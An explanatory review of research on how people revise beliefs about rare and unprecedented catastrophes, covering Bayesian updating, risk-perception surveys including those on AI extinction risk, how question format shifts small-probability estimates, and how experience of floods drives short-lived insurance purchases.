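# How people update beliefs about remote or unfamiliar catastrophic risks, and what changes their concern

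## What it means to change one's mind about a disaster that has never happened

Catastrophic risks are possible events that would kill or ruin very many people. The usual examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, extreme climate change and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. Existential risks are the subset that would end humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. Pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, so history is some guide to the next one. It is a much weaker guide to a war fought with thousands of nuclear warheads, and no guide to human extinction.

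People hold opinions even about disasters that have never happened, and sometimes they revise them. Psychologists and economists have studied how people revise their beliefs, often with materials far removed from catastrophe, such as decks of cards, basketball games and household technologies. Applying their results to a disaster without precedent takes some care, and it helps to start with what a person changes when they change their mind.

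### Five things that one question can mix

A person's answer to "How worried are you about nuclear war?" can reflect several different judgements. Probability is how likely they think the event is, and severity is how bad they think it would be. Concern is how worried they say they are. Salience is how high they rank the issue among the most important problems, and action is what they do about it, such as storing water, giving money or changing their vote.

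Perceived likelihood, expected severity, worry, priority and action can be high or low in different combinations without any inconsistency. A person may put the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 2%, expect it to kill hundreds of millions, feel little worry from day to day, rank it well below housing costs, and do nothing. If an argument then persuades them that the chance is 4%, they have made a large update (a change in a stated probability or belief after new information), but a survey that measured only worry might miss it completely.

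People judge the probability and severity of a disaster differently when a survey asks about each. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) had 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters rate 18 risks from AI for likelihood and impact. Both groups thought existential risks such as the collapse of civilisation were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much more damaging. Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both scales. Few experts responded, as the researchers emailed 8,000 people to get those 120, but the ordering was the same in both groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that separating the two ratings is useful in practice, because people who disagree about likelihood need to discuss what could cause the disaster, while people who disagree about impact need to discuss what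 would follow from it.

### Bayes' rule, with one example

For probability there is a standard of correct revision. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, says how far a given piece of information should move a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person assigns to the danger before getting new information, and the posterior is the probability they assign afterward. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing that information if the danger is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if the danger is not real.

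Suppose a scientific report comes out that would be ten times more likely to appear if some danger were real than if it were not. One reader initially puts the probability of the danger being real at 1 in 1,000, which is odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 999, or a probability of about 1%. Another reader starts at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The same multiplication gives 10 to 4, or about 71%.

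The first reader goes on with the day and the second is badly alarmed, yet both have read the report correctly. The second reader moved more than fifty times as far in percentage points, but the two gave the evidence exactly the same weight. When a study reports how many points an argument moved people, that figure depends heavily on where they started. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the first reader would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,500 to reach 71%, which is more than three reports as strong as this one would supply. Each report would also have to bring new information, so ten newspaper articles about the same report would count as only one report.

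Bayes' rule does not supply the likelihood ratio or the prior, and for an unprecedented danger both require judgement. A reader who suspects that the scientists would have warned of the danger whether or not it was real should use a likelihood ratio close to 1, and so should hardly change their mind. The prior for a river flood can be based on past records. For a catastrophe caused by a new technology, one person may start from the many new technologies that did not end the world, and another from the fate of species that met a more capable competitor. Both starting points are defensible, but they lead to very different priors.

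### Coherence without feedback

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred different days can check whether it rained on about seventy of them. Nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way, because no one would be left to learn from an extinction, and a period without one is only weak evidence about the risk. A catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1% has about a 90% chance of not happening in a given decade, and one with a yearly chance of 0.1% has about a 99% chance of not happening, so ten years without a catastrophe barely help to distinguish between the two risks, even though one is ten times the other.

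*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) distinguishes between learning about a risk from personal experience and learning about it from descriptions, such as warnings, statistics and images. Descriptions can cover events that have not happened yet, or that nobody will ever experience, so people learn about an unprecedented disaster mostly from them. This matters because people choose differently when they have read about a rare event than when they have sampled outcomes themselves, a difference known as the description-experience gap.

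Without feedback, it is hard to tell whether a belief about a disaster is accurate, but it is still possible to check whether a person revises it coherently. Suppose the reader, again at 20%, is waiting for the result of a safety test. The test has a 50% chance of giving an alarming result if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it is not, which is again a ratio of ten. An alarming result should raise the reader's estimate to 71%, and a reassuring one should lower it to about 12%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, is exactly 20%. Someone who plans to become more worried after bad news but no less worried after good news is therefore breaking the rule, whether or not the danger is real.

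*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) uses a related property as a test that does not require knowing the true probability. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief over time, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability. Uncertainty is therefore largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a person who follows Bayes' rule, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. This is because such a person changes their belief only when they learn something, and learning should leave them less uncertain. In the safety-test example, both quantities are about 0.043.

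Someone whose estimate of the probability of nuclear war rises from 5% to 20% and falls back with the headlines, twice, has a total movement of 0.09. Their uncertainty ends where it began, at 0.0475, which is the most that a coherent person's beliefs could be expected to move in total. One such episode doesn't prove overreaction, because this limit holds only on average, but a habit of them would be a sign of it. The test doesn't detect a failure to update, so a person who says 1% for forty years passes it even if they have ignored all the evidence in that time.

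### How people actually revise

Experiments on how people update their beliefs go back to the 1960s. In the classic design, an experimenter fills two bags with different mixtures of coloured poker chips, secretly picks one, draws chips from it, and asks how likely it is that they came from each bag. Because the mixtures are known, Bayes' rule gives the right answer. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, reported three experiments in which people usually revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which they called conservatism. The conservatism did not depend on the prior, and it shrank as each piece of data became less informative.

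In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a 1960s essay republished as Edwards (2013), the psychologist Ward Edwards estimated that people need roughly two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. He thought this was mainly because people understand what each observation means by itself but are poor at combining several.

Underreaction long looked like the general rule. Augenblick and colleagues noticed that this was partly because of the evidence experimenters had chosen to show people. In earlier studies that gave participants a single draw, the draw pointed to the correct answer at least 60% of the time. Augenblick's team therefore tested 16 strengths of evidence, from nearly worthless to nearly conclusive. Five hundred people recruited online saw one card from either a green deck with more spades or a purple deck with more diamonds, and stated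 the probability that it came from each deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, numbers awkward enough to discourage exact calculation.

Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but people treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as only about two-thirds as strong. They went from overreacting to underreacting at the point where a card indicated the correct deck 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. According to the curve the researchers fitted to these answers, people treat evidence with a ratio of 10 as if the ratio were about 5. The reader who started at 20% would then reach about 57% instead of 71%, and the reader who started at 1 in 1,000 would reach about 0.5%.

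Augenblick and colleagues propose that people usually know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but have only a rough idea of how far, so they shade their estimate of its strength towards the middle. As a result, they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Edwards's account cannot fully explain the findings, because people still underreacted to a single highly informative card, which left no series of observations to combine. A further treatment gave his account some support, though, as participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength.

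The pattern also appeared outside the card game. In a second experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after a shot. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which have little effect on the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Betting prices for about 260,000 sporting events showed the same pattern, as did prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Prices moved more than the news justified when the deadline was far away, though option prices moved less than it justified in the last two weeks. Prices are an imperfect record of belief because they also reflect traders' appetite for risk, but finding the same pattern in such different settings is good evidence that it isn't limited to one of them.

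If the finding carries over to catastrophes, it predicts that the public will overreact to minor headlines and underreact to the rare piece of decisive evidence. That is a large extrapolation, because the lowest prior in any of the card experiments was 1 in 4, not 1 in 1,000. The theory also assumes that people pay attention to the news and agree about which way it points, but they can often read news about catastrophic risk either way. A foiled bioterror plot, for example, can suggest that the threat is serious or that the police are good at their job. When people are unsure of the direction, the same theory predicts that they will generally update too little. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, find that the weak-strong pattern holds when people neglect one feature of the evidence, but that neglecting several can make them overreact to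 weak and strong evidence alike. People could neglect many features of a real warning, including who issued it, how often such warnings prove false and whether it repeats an older one.

Practice helps a little. In the card experiments, people made larger errors in the early rounds than in the later ones, but no one can practice this way on a disaster that has never happened.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and liking

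Bayes' rule applies to probabilities, not to how worried a person ought to feel. When people call something "risky", they often mean more than that it is likely to kill someone.

In the late 1970s a group of psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, among them Paul Slovic, began asking people directly how they judged risks. In their method, which became known as the psychometric approach, participants rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. In the first study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They also rated nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether people take it on voluntarily and whether they know about it. The nine ratings reduced largely to two dimensions, which predicted well how people traded off the risk they would accept against the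 benefit they saw.

The two dimensions are dread, the sense that a risk is uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic, and unfamiliarity, the sense that it is new, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on almost every characteristic. People rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and much less dreadful. Across the 30 items, people tended to judge a hazard riskier the more they dreaded it and the more likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal. The raters were 76 members of one civic group, who do not represent a whole country, and because the ratings were collected all at once, they cannot show whether dread produces the judgement of risk or the reverse. But a much larger set of ratings was gathered soon afterwards, and researchers who repeated that exercise in 1987 got similar results.

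Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) presented this research as a guide for policy-makers and argued that well-meant policies may fail if regulators do not understand how the public thinks about hazards. Two dangers with the same expected number of deaths can cause very different amounts of concern. New information can also raise concern by making a danger seem less controllable, even if people think it is no more likely than before.

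Judgments of risk are also tied to how much people like a technology. People who see a technology as more useful tend to see it as less risky, even though many of the most powerful technologies are both very useful and very dangerous. The original League of Women Voters study found hardly any such link, but *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a consistent pattern in later research on subjects from gene technology to nuclear energy. A common explanation is the affect heuristic, set out by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in 2000, in which people judge both risk and benefit from their overall good or bad feeling about a thing. (It differs from availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.) If this explanation is right, praising a technology's usefulness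 can make it seem safer even when the praise doesn't mention safety. The correlation alone does not establish the explanation, since people may also have good reasons to think that societies keep useful technologies and make them safer.

Brauner and colleagues applied this survey tradition to AI, asking 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Experts thought the scenarios were more likely to come true than the public did, but also less risky and more beneficial. A single question about "AI risk" would have hidden these opposite differences on likelihood and risk.

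The survey had no questions about dread or unfamiliarity, so its results can't be used to place AI next to nuclear power on the older map. Researchers who try to place it will have to decide what people are rating, because the same respondent could put "AI" at either end of the familiarity scale, depending on whether they thought of a chatbot they use every morning to write emails or of humans losing control over AI.

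## How small probabilities are asked about, and why the answers shift

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) spent four months discussing threats to humanity and estimating their probabilities (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). To compare their forecasts with those of ordinary people, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates.

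### The same people, two very different answers

In the first round, the graduates answered in percentages. Their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said this raised the question of whether the team had learned anything from consulting the experts.

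The researchers then went back to the same sample, but first showed people about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

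The AI figure had fallen by a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 160 million deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to fewer than 300. By Bayes' rule, a change that large would take overwhelming evidence that AI is safe, and facts about lightning and presidents are not evidence about AI. The respondents probably had the same vague sense both times that extinction was unlikely, and turned it into a number differently the second time.

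Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. The problem extends beyond people who take surveys for pay. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI but put the chance that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15%.

The figure of 1 in 30 million is not reliable evidence of what people really think, because when the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number on the new list. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have wanted to say "as unlikely as it gets" and picked whatever number would express that.

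### Format or examples?

In the second round, people answered in "1 in X" instead of percentages, and they also saw the examples. Either change could have lowered the answers. People asked for a percentage may think in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Seeing a list of very rare events may pull answers towards the probabilities of those events, an effect called anchoring. The same people were also answering for a second time, and repeating a question can suggest that the first answer was wrong.

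To separate these causes, researchers would need to divide a new sample at random into four groups, one for each combination of format and examples. For extinction by AI, the institute's survey supplies only two of the four results:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | 2% | no data |
| **"1 in X"** | no data | 1 in 30 million |

If the "1 in X" format causes the drop, people who answer in that format without seeing any examples should also give tiny probabilities. If the examples cause it, people who see them and answer in percentages should type something like 0.000003%. A fuller experiment would also vary the examples, because a list of only fairly common events might raise people's answers.

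*Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) is the closest existing test, though it predates the tournament. It reports three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of hazards on different numeric scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some participants also saw other risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and the comparison risks did not reduce that effect. They did curb gross overestimates of rare events, but changed estimates of more common events less. Format and examples therefore probably both contributed to the drop in the institute's survey, though these studies cannot show how much each contributed when the event is human extinction.

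Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then revised the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. This was only one person answering one question, and Karger said nobody yet knew whether examples help on average. A larger experiment led by a collaborator, Pavel Atanasov, was comparing ways of asking about low probabilities. Forecasts from the first few hundred people suggested that some ways produce more accurate answers than others.

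Researchers can run such tests only where they know the truth. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled all the information people saw, so each question had a right answer. They found that laypeople can be highly accurate, but that their accuracy depends strongly on how they are asked. Human extinction, unlike death from lightning, has no base rate, meaning a frequency in past records. Karger proposes moving from one kind of question to the other in steps, for example by asking how likely a person will be to die from lightning fifty years from now, a question for which past records are still of some use.

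The form of a question affects experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, used two kinds of question about when AI would reach various abilities. One gave a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year by which the event would be that likely, while the other gave a number of years and asked for the probability. Both ask for points on the same curve, so a consistent person's answers should fit together, but the form affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey.

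We don't know whether the tournament's experts and superforecasters would also have given far lower numbers if asked for a "1 in X" estimate. An institute employee guessed, in the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, that the effect would be weaker for them because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times weaker than it was for the public, it would still lower an estimate by a factor of 600.

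### Rare deaths and common ones

Long before anyone polled the public about extinction, the Oregon psychologists who developed the ratings of dread studied how people judge the frequency of ordinary deaths. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 74 people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. As a starting point, they told some participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the rest that electrocution killed 1,000.

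People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Botulism killed about two Americans a year, but the average estimate was 379 in the group given the car accident figure and 88 in the other group. Heart disease killed 738,000, but the average estimates were 25,900 and 21,503. Heart disease was hundreds of thousands of times as deadly as botulism, but only about 70 times as deadly in the first group's estimates and about 240 times in the second's.

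Some of this compression may be random error, since a guess about a cause that kills two people can be too high by much more than it can be too low. But people also made consistent errors about particular causes. They thought floods killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed nine times as many. The researchers found that the amount of coverage each cause received in the local newspaper helped predict these errors. The newspaper reported homicides almost ten times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common. Warning people about these sources of bias did not enable them to correct their estimates.

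The starting figure also affected people's estimates. Those who began from 50,000 car deaths gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than those who began from 1,000 electrocutions. But the two groups ranked the causes in nearly the same order, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that surveys show which of two disasters people think is likelier more reliably than they show how likely people think either one is.

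The 1978 result doesn't show that the public's 2% for extinction is too high. People tend to overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones, but nobody has the data to establish whether the chance of extinction by AI is small. If it is large, the same tendency would make people's answers too low.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some people write "50%" to express uncertainty rather than to estimate a probability. In interviews that Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin reported in 1999, people thought aloud while answering probability questions and often used "fifty-fifty" in this way. In later surveys that asked people to explain their answers, those who had said 50% were more likely than others to choose "no one can know the chances" or to say they had no idea.

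Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, tested whether visual scales improve answers by asking 5,366 people in the Netherlands to judge their chances of dying, catching flu and other health events. They randomly assigned people to type a number, click on a line from 0% to 100%, or click on the line and then refine the answer under a magnifier. Both visual scales produced fewer answers of 50%, 0% and 100% than typing did, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. Answers on all three scales still correlated with health behaviour and outcomes, so stated probabilities are informative even when the format affects them.

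Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" can badly distort a measured change in belief. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and the other 20 write 50% because they have no idea. The average is 10.8%. All 100 then read an article. The first 80 keep their answer, but the other 20 learn enough to form a view and settle on 5%. The average falls to 1.8%. A researcher might report that the article reassured people, when 20 of them had gone from having no opinion to thinking the catastrophe five times as likely as everyone else did. The median would not show this change, because it is 1% both times.

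To measure very small probabilities, researchers have tried a scale that magnifies the range from 0% to 1%. Critics objected that the magnification itself nudges people towards low answers. A later version first shows everyone an ordinary scale and magnifies the bottom only for people who answer below 1%, so it doesn't suggest a low answer to everyone else. Bruine de Bruin and Carman report that with the later version, fewer people answered 0% and the answers better predicted people's attitudes and behaviour. This version still can't help people who would say 2% when they mean one in a million, because they never see the magnified section.

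### Concerned about the odds or the outcome?

Many polls measure concern rather than perceived probability. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Two people who think this equally unlikely may give different answers, "not very" if they take the question to be about the odds and "very" if they take it to be about how terrible the outcome would be. People also guess at what a pollster wants to know, and some may say "very concerned" just to show that they take the subject seriously.

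Windschitl (2003), in *Measuring and Conceptualizing Perceptions of Vulnerability/Likelihood*, notes that theories of health behaviour usually define perceived risk as a combination of how likely a person thinks a harm is and how severe it would be. A rating of concern can combine the two in the same way. If a film about nuclear winter raises concern by ten points, viewers may now think that nuclear war is more likely, or only that it would be worse. Separate ratings of likelihood and impact, like those Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected, would distinguish between these explanations.

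An open-ended question avoids suggesting the danger to people. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a survey that asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years, and counts how many mention AI, robots or computers. This measures whether AI comes to mind, but someone who lists it third may still think it very unlikely to cause extinction.

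### Measuring a change

Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch point out in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (2013) that risk research has no standard measure of subjective probability. Researchers studying persuasion can manage without one by asking the same people the same question in the same format before and after they read an argument. The first answer may be far from the truth, but a change of format cannot explain any difference between the two answers.

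A change in answers can still come from other things, such as that week's news or the experience of answering twice. Researchers can measure how much answers change anyway by randomly assigning some people to a control group that answers both times without reading the argument. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard, but they surveyed only people who attended, so they had no control group. A control group doesn't remove demand effects, which occur when participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. People who have just read a case for alarm can easily guess. Giving the control group an equally long text on another subject at least makes the two experiences more alike.

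The control group also shows how much individual answers change when nothing relevant has happened. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and each group has 100 people. Chance alone will then often produce a gap of two points between the groups' average changes, and even a gap of four is only borderline evidence that the argument worked.

Some question formats produce less noisy answers than others. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares two formats across 36 forecasting questions. In one, people gave probabilities for fixed ranges of outcomes. In the other, they gave quantiles, such as the value they thought the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below. The quantile answers were considerably more consistent. Extinction has no quantiles because it either happens or doesn't, but researchers could ask for quantiles of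 related quantities, such as the number of deaths in a pandemic.

Running the same experiment in both percentages and "1 in X" would also help. If an argument doubled people's estimates in both formats, say from 2% to 4% and from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 15 million, researchers could trust the doubling without knowing which starting estimate was right. If the estimates rose in only one format, the result would depend on the format as much as on the argument.

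Researchers need to ask again weeks or months later, because an answer given minutes after reading an argument may not last. Bruine de Bruin and Carman got 82% of their respondents to return after a few months, a good rate, but those who returned were on average more than five years older than those who did not. A follow-up should compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, and check whether the people who dropped out had initially reacted differently to the argument.

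## Learning from experience: quiet years, disasters and near misses

Between surveys, most people read no arguments about catastrophic risk. They go on living near the river or the volcano, and usually nothing happens. When a danger is rare, most people conclude from these uneventful months that there is little to worry about.

### What most people see

If a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, and one year does not affect the next, the chance of living through *n* years without seeing it is

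(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Take a "1-in-100-year" flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and people who spend 30 years in the same house. The chance of seeing no such flood is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Another 22% see exactly one, and about 4% see two or more. The average is correct, at 0.3 floods per person, but nobody's own record looks like the average. Going by experience alone, three-quarters of these people would put the yearly chance at zero, and the rest would put it at 1 in 30 or higher, at least three times too high. (Neighbours share their floods, so in practice the split runs more between towns than within them.)

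The same arithmetic can make people who live beside a volcano feel safe. Nearly 800,000 people live in the red zone around Vesuvius, which last erupted in March 1944. Hertwig and Wulff model their experience with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a run of identical outcomes. After *n* quiet days, the rule puts the chance of another quiet day at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is above 99.9% for someone who has lived there for 20 years. Counted as 20 quiet years, the same record gives about a 5% chance of an eruption in the next year and a one in three chance in the next ten. None of these numbers is a good forecast, because the rule uses nothing that volcanologists know. But residents experience the record one day at a time, and it can justify confidence about tomorrow without justifying confidence about the next decade.

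### Reading the odds and sampling them

Psychologists can reproduce this in minutes with a computer and small sums of money. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read each gamble's possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could click each as often as they liked. Each click drew one outcome for free. They then made a single choice for real money.

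One of the six problems offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Deciding whether to buy insurance has the same structure. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes protective decisions generally as a choice between a sure loss and a chance of a much larger one. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who clicked. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, although only 25 people in each group faced any one problem.

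The students who clicked sampled little, with a median of 15 clicks per problem across both buttons, and 78% of the time they saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 people who saw the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent clicks also had more influence. The second half of a person's sample predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%. This further reduces the weight people give to rare events, because they have seldom happened recently.

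The readers' caution fits prospect theory, a model of how people choose between risky options. In prospect theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which can differ from the outcome's probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the following weights for losses:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

The model gives a stated 5% chance of a loss a weight of about 11%, and a 10% chance a weight of about 17%. In the Haifa problem, the difference between 10% and 17% is enough to reverse the choice. The model also assumes that losses hurt slightly less than in proportion to their size, so a loss of *x* counts as *x*^0.88, up to a constant that cancels out here. A loss of 3 then counts as 2.6 and a loss of 32 as 21.1. If people gave the loss of 32 a weight of 10%, the gamble would count as 2.1, less than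 the 2.6 for the sure loss, and they should take it. With a weight of 17%, the gamble counts as 3.6, and the sure loss looks better.

Researchers infer decision weights from people's choices, so the weights don't measure beliefs. A person can know that the chance is exactly 10% and still choose as if it were 17%. The curve is also of limited use for catastrophes, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to the choices of 25 people and described it as a reasonably good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Below that range, people may overweight a stated risk or ignore it altogether, as when they fail to buy subsidised flood insurance (Weber, 2006, *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*).

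Later research has confirmed the description-experience gap, though it is usually smaller than in Haifa. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly disappeared when both were risky. Hertwig and Wulff give an average of 13.3 points for events with a probability of 5% or less.

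Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes Fox and Hadar's suggestion that it comes from sampling error. On this view, people who have not met a rare event are reasoning sensibly from a misleading sample. Sampling error does matter. In 36% of the trials that Wulff and colleagues examined, people stopped sampling before they had seen every possible outcome. But when they selected 3,681 trials in which the sampled frequencies closely matched the true ones, a gap remained, so something else must contribute. The dispute matters less for catastrophes, because almost everyone's sample contains none, and sampling error is then enough to make people neglect the danger.

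### When a warning competes with experience

Outside the laboratory, people often have both a description of a danger and some experience of it. Hertwig and Wulff distinguish four situations, in which a person has description, experience, both or neither, and illustrate them with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Between 2 and 16 in every 10,000 children have a seizure with fever after the injection. A first-time parent who has only read about seizures may give them too much weight. A doctor who ignores the statistics and relies on experience may give them too little, since at the lowest rate a doctor would have to vaccinate 3,466 children to have an even chance of seeing one seizure.

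People who have neither a description of a risk nor experience of it have to reason by analogy. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that researchers in Wuhan may have been in this position when the first reports of COVID-19 appeared, and could only ask whether the new virus was more like a common cold or MERS, a deadlier coronavirus disease.

Most people who hear warnings about nuclear war or a collapsing dam have also lived for years without such a disaster. When a warning conflicts with their experience, the experience often influences them more. A warning has more influence on people who hear it before they start taking a risk than on people who have already taken it safely many times, and its influence can fade as safe experiences follow. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear tests between 1984 and March 2020. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that living through these tests helps to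 explain why many South Koreans now ignore the launches, which alarm foreign visitors who have only read about the threat.

A single bad experience can have the opposite effect. A cat that has sat on a hot stove may avoid all stoves afterward, and so never learn that most are cold. People who can't avoid the activity that hurt them get a chance to relearn. In a study of young drivers that Hertwig and Wulff describe, hard stops, sharp turns and other signs of risky driving fell sharply after a severe collision and stayed low for at least two months, then rebounded in the third month, though not to their old level.

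### After a flood

Weber predicts the same pattern for rare dangers in general. People who learn from experience and give most weight to recent events will on average worry too little about these dangers, but too much just after a disaster.

Flood insurance in the United States allows a large-scale test of this prediction. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy from a federal programme. The programme doesn't raise a home's premium after a flood, so a change in sales is unlikely to reflect a change in price. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) combined records of these policies with records of large regional floods from 1990 to 2007. It compared the number of policies per person in each flooded community with the number in the year before the flood, adjusting for statewide changes from year to year.

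Before a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person showed no clear trend. In the year after one, it was 9% higher, so a town with 100 policies before the flood would have about 109. The number then fell steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the level before the flood. When another flood struck the same community, the rise and fall repeated. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance (2014)*, a study of 153 counties in Georgia from 1978 to 2010, also found that recent floods raised purchases only briefly.

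A jump in insurance purchases after a flood can be rational, because a flood is evidence about the chance of future floods. But most American communities have decades of flood records, and one more flood adds little to them. Gallagher simulated homeowners who updated by Bayes' rule using 50 years of records, and their beliefs did not match the pattern of purchases. Simulated homeowners who gave recent floods more weight, or knew only about recent ones, matched it better. Expensive floods raised purchases no more than cheaper ones, which suggests that homeowners were revising their estimates of how likely a flood was, not how much damage it would do.

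The decline could have happened without anyone forgetting the flood, because people who lived through it may have moved away and newcomers may not know about it. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed near its new level in shrinking ones. But counties with many arrivals responded to floods in much the same way as counties with few. Gallagher's data cover communities, not households, so they don't show how much of the decline came from forgetting and how much from migration.

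Over longer periods, people who lived through a disaster are replaced by generations who didn't. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of 1,300 settlements and their history of major floods, in which the second generation moved back from safer sites towards the river.

Nearby communities that were not flooded also bought more insurance. In those that shared a television market with a flooded community, the increase was about a third as large as in the flooded community and did not depend on distance from the flood. People who had seen a flood only on the news evidently responded to it too.

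### Weather and a pandemic

Weber used the laboratory findings to explain why climate change worried the public so little in the mid-2000s. Few people had suffered noticeable harm from it, and the statistics they read described damage that seemed distant and abstract. Climate scientists were more worried, and Weber suggested this was partly because they had watched the ice change in the Arctic. Weber expected everyone else to learn eventually as they experienced more of the damage, though perhaps too late to prevent it.

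People learn this way only if they connect the event to its cause. For example, they will treat a flooded street as experience of climate change only if they think climate change contributed to the flood. This may be one reason the evidence so far is weak. Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (2019). They found some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme weather on opinion, but the results were mixed overall, and the studies differed too much to compare easily. They advised researchers to separate the weather people report from the weather instruments record. People who already worry about climate change may be quicker to notice and remember a hot summer, so a study that relies on their memories could mistake an effect of concern for its cause.

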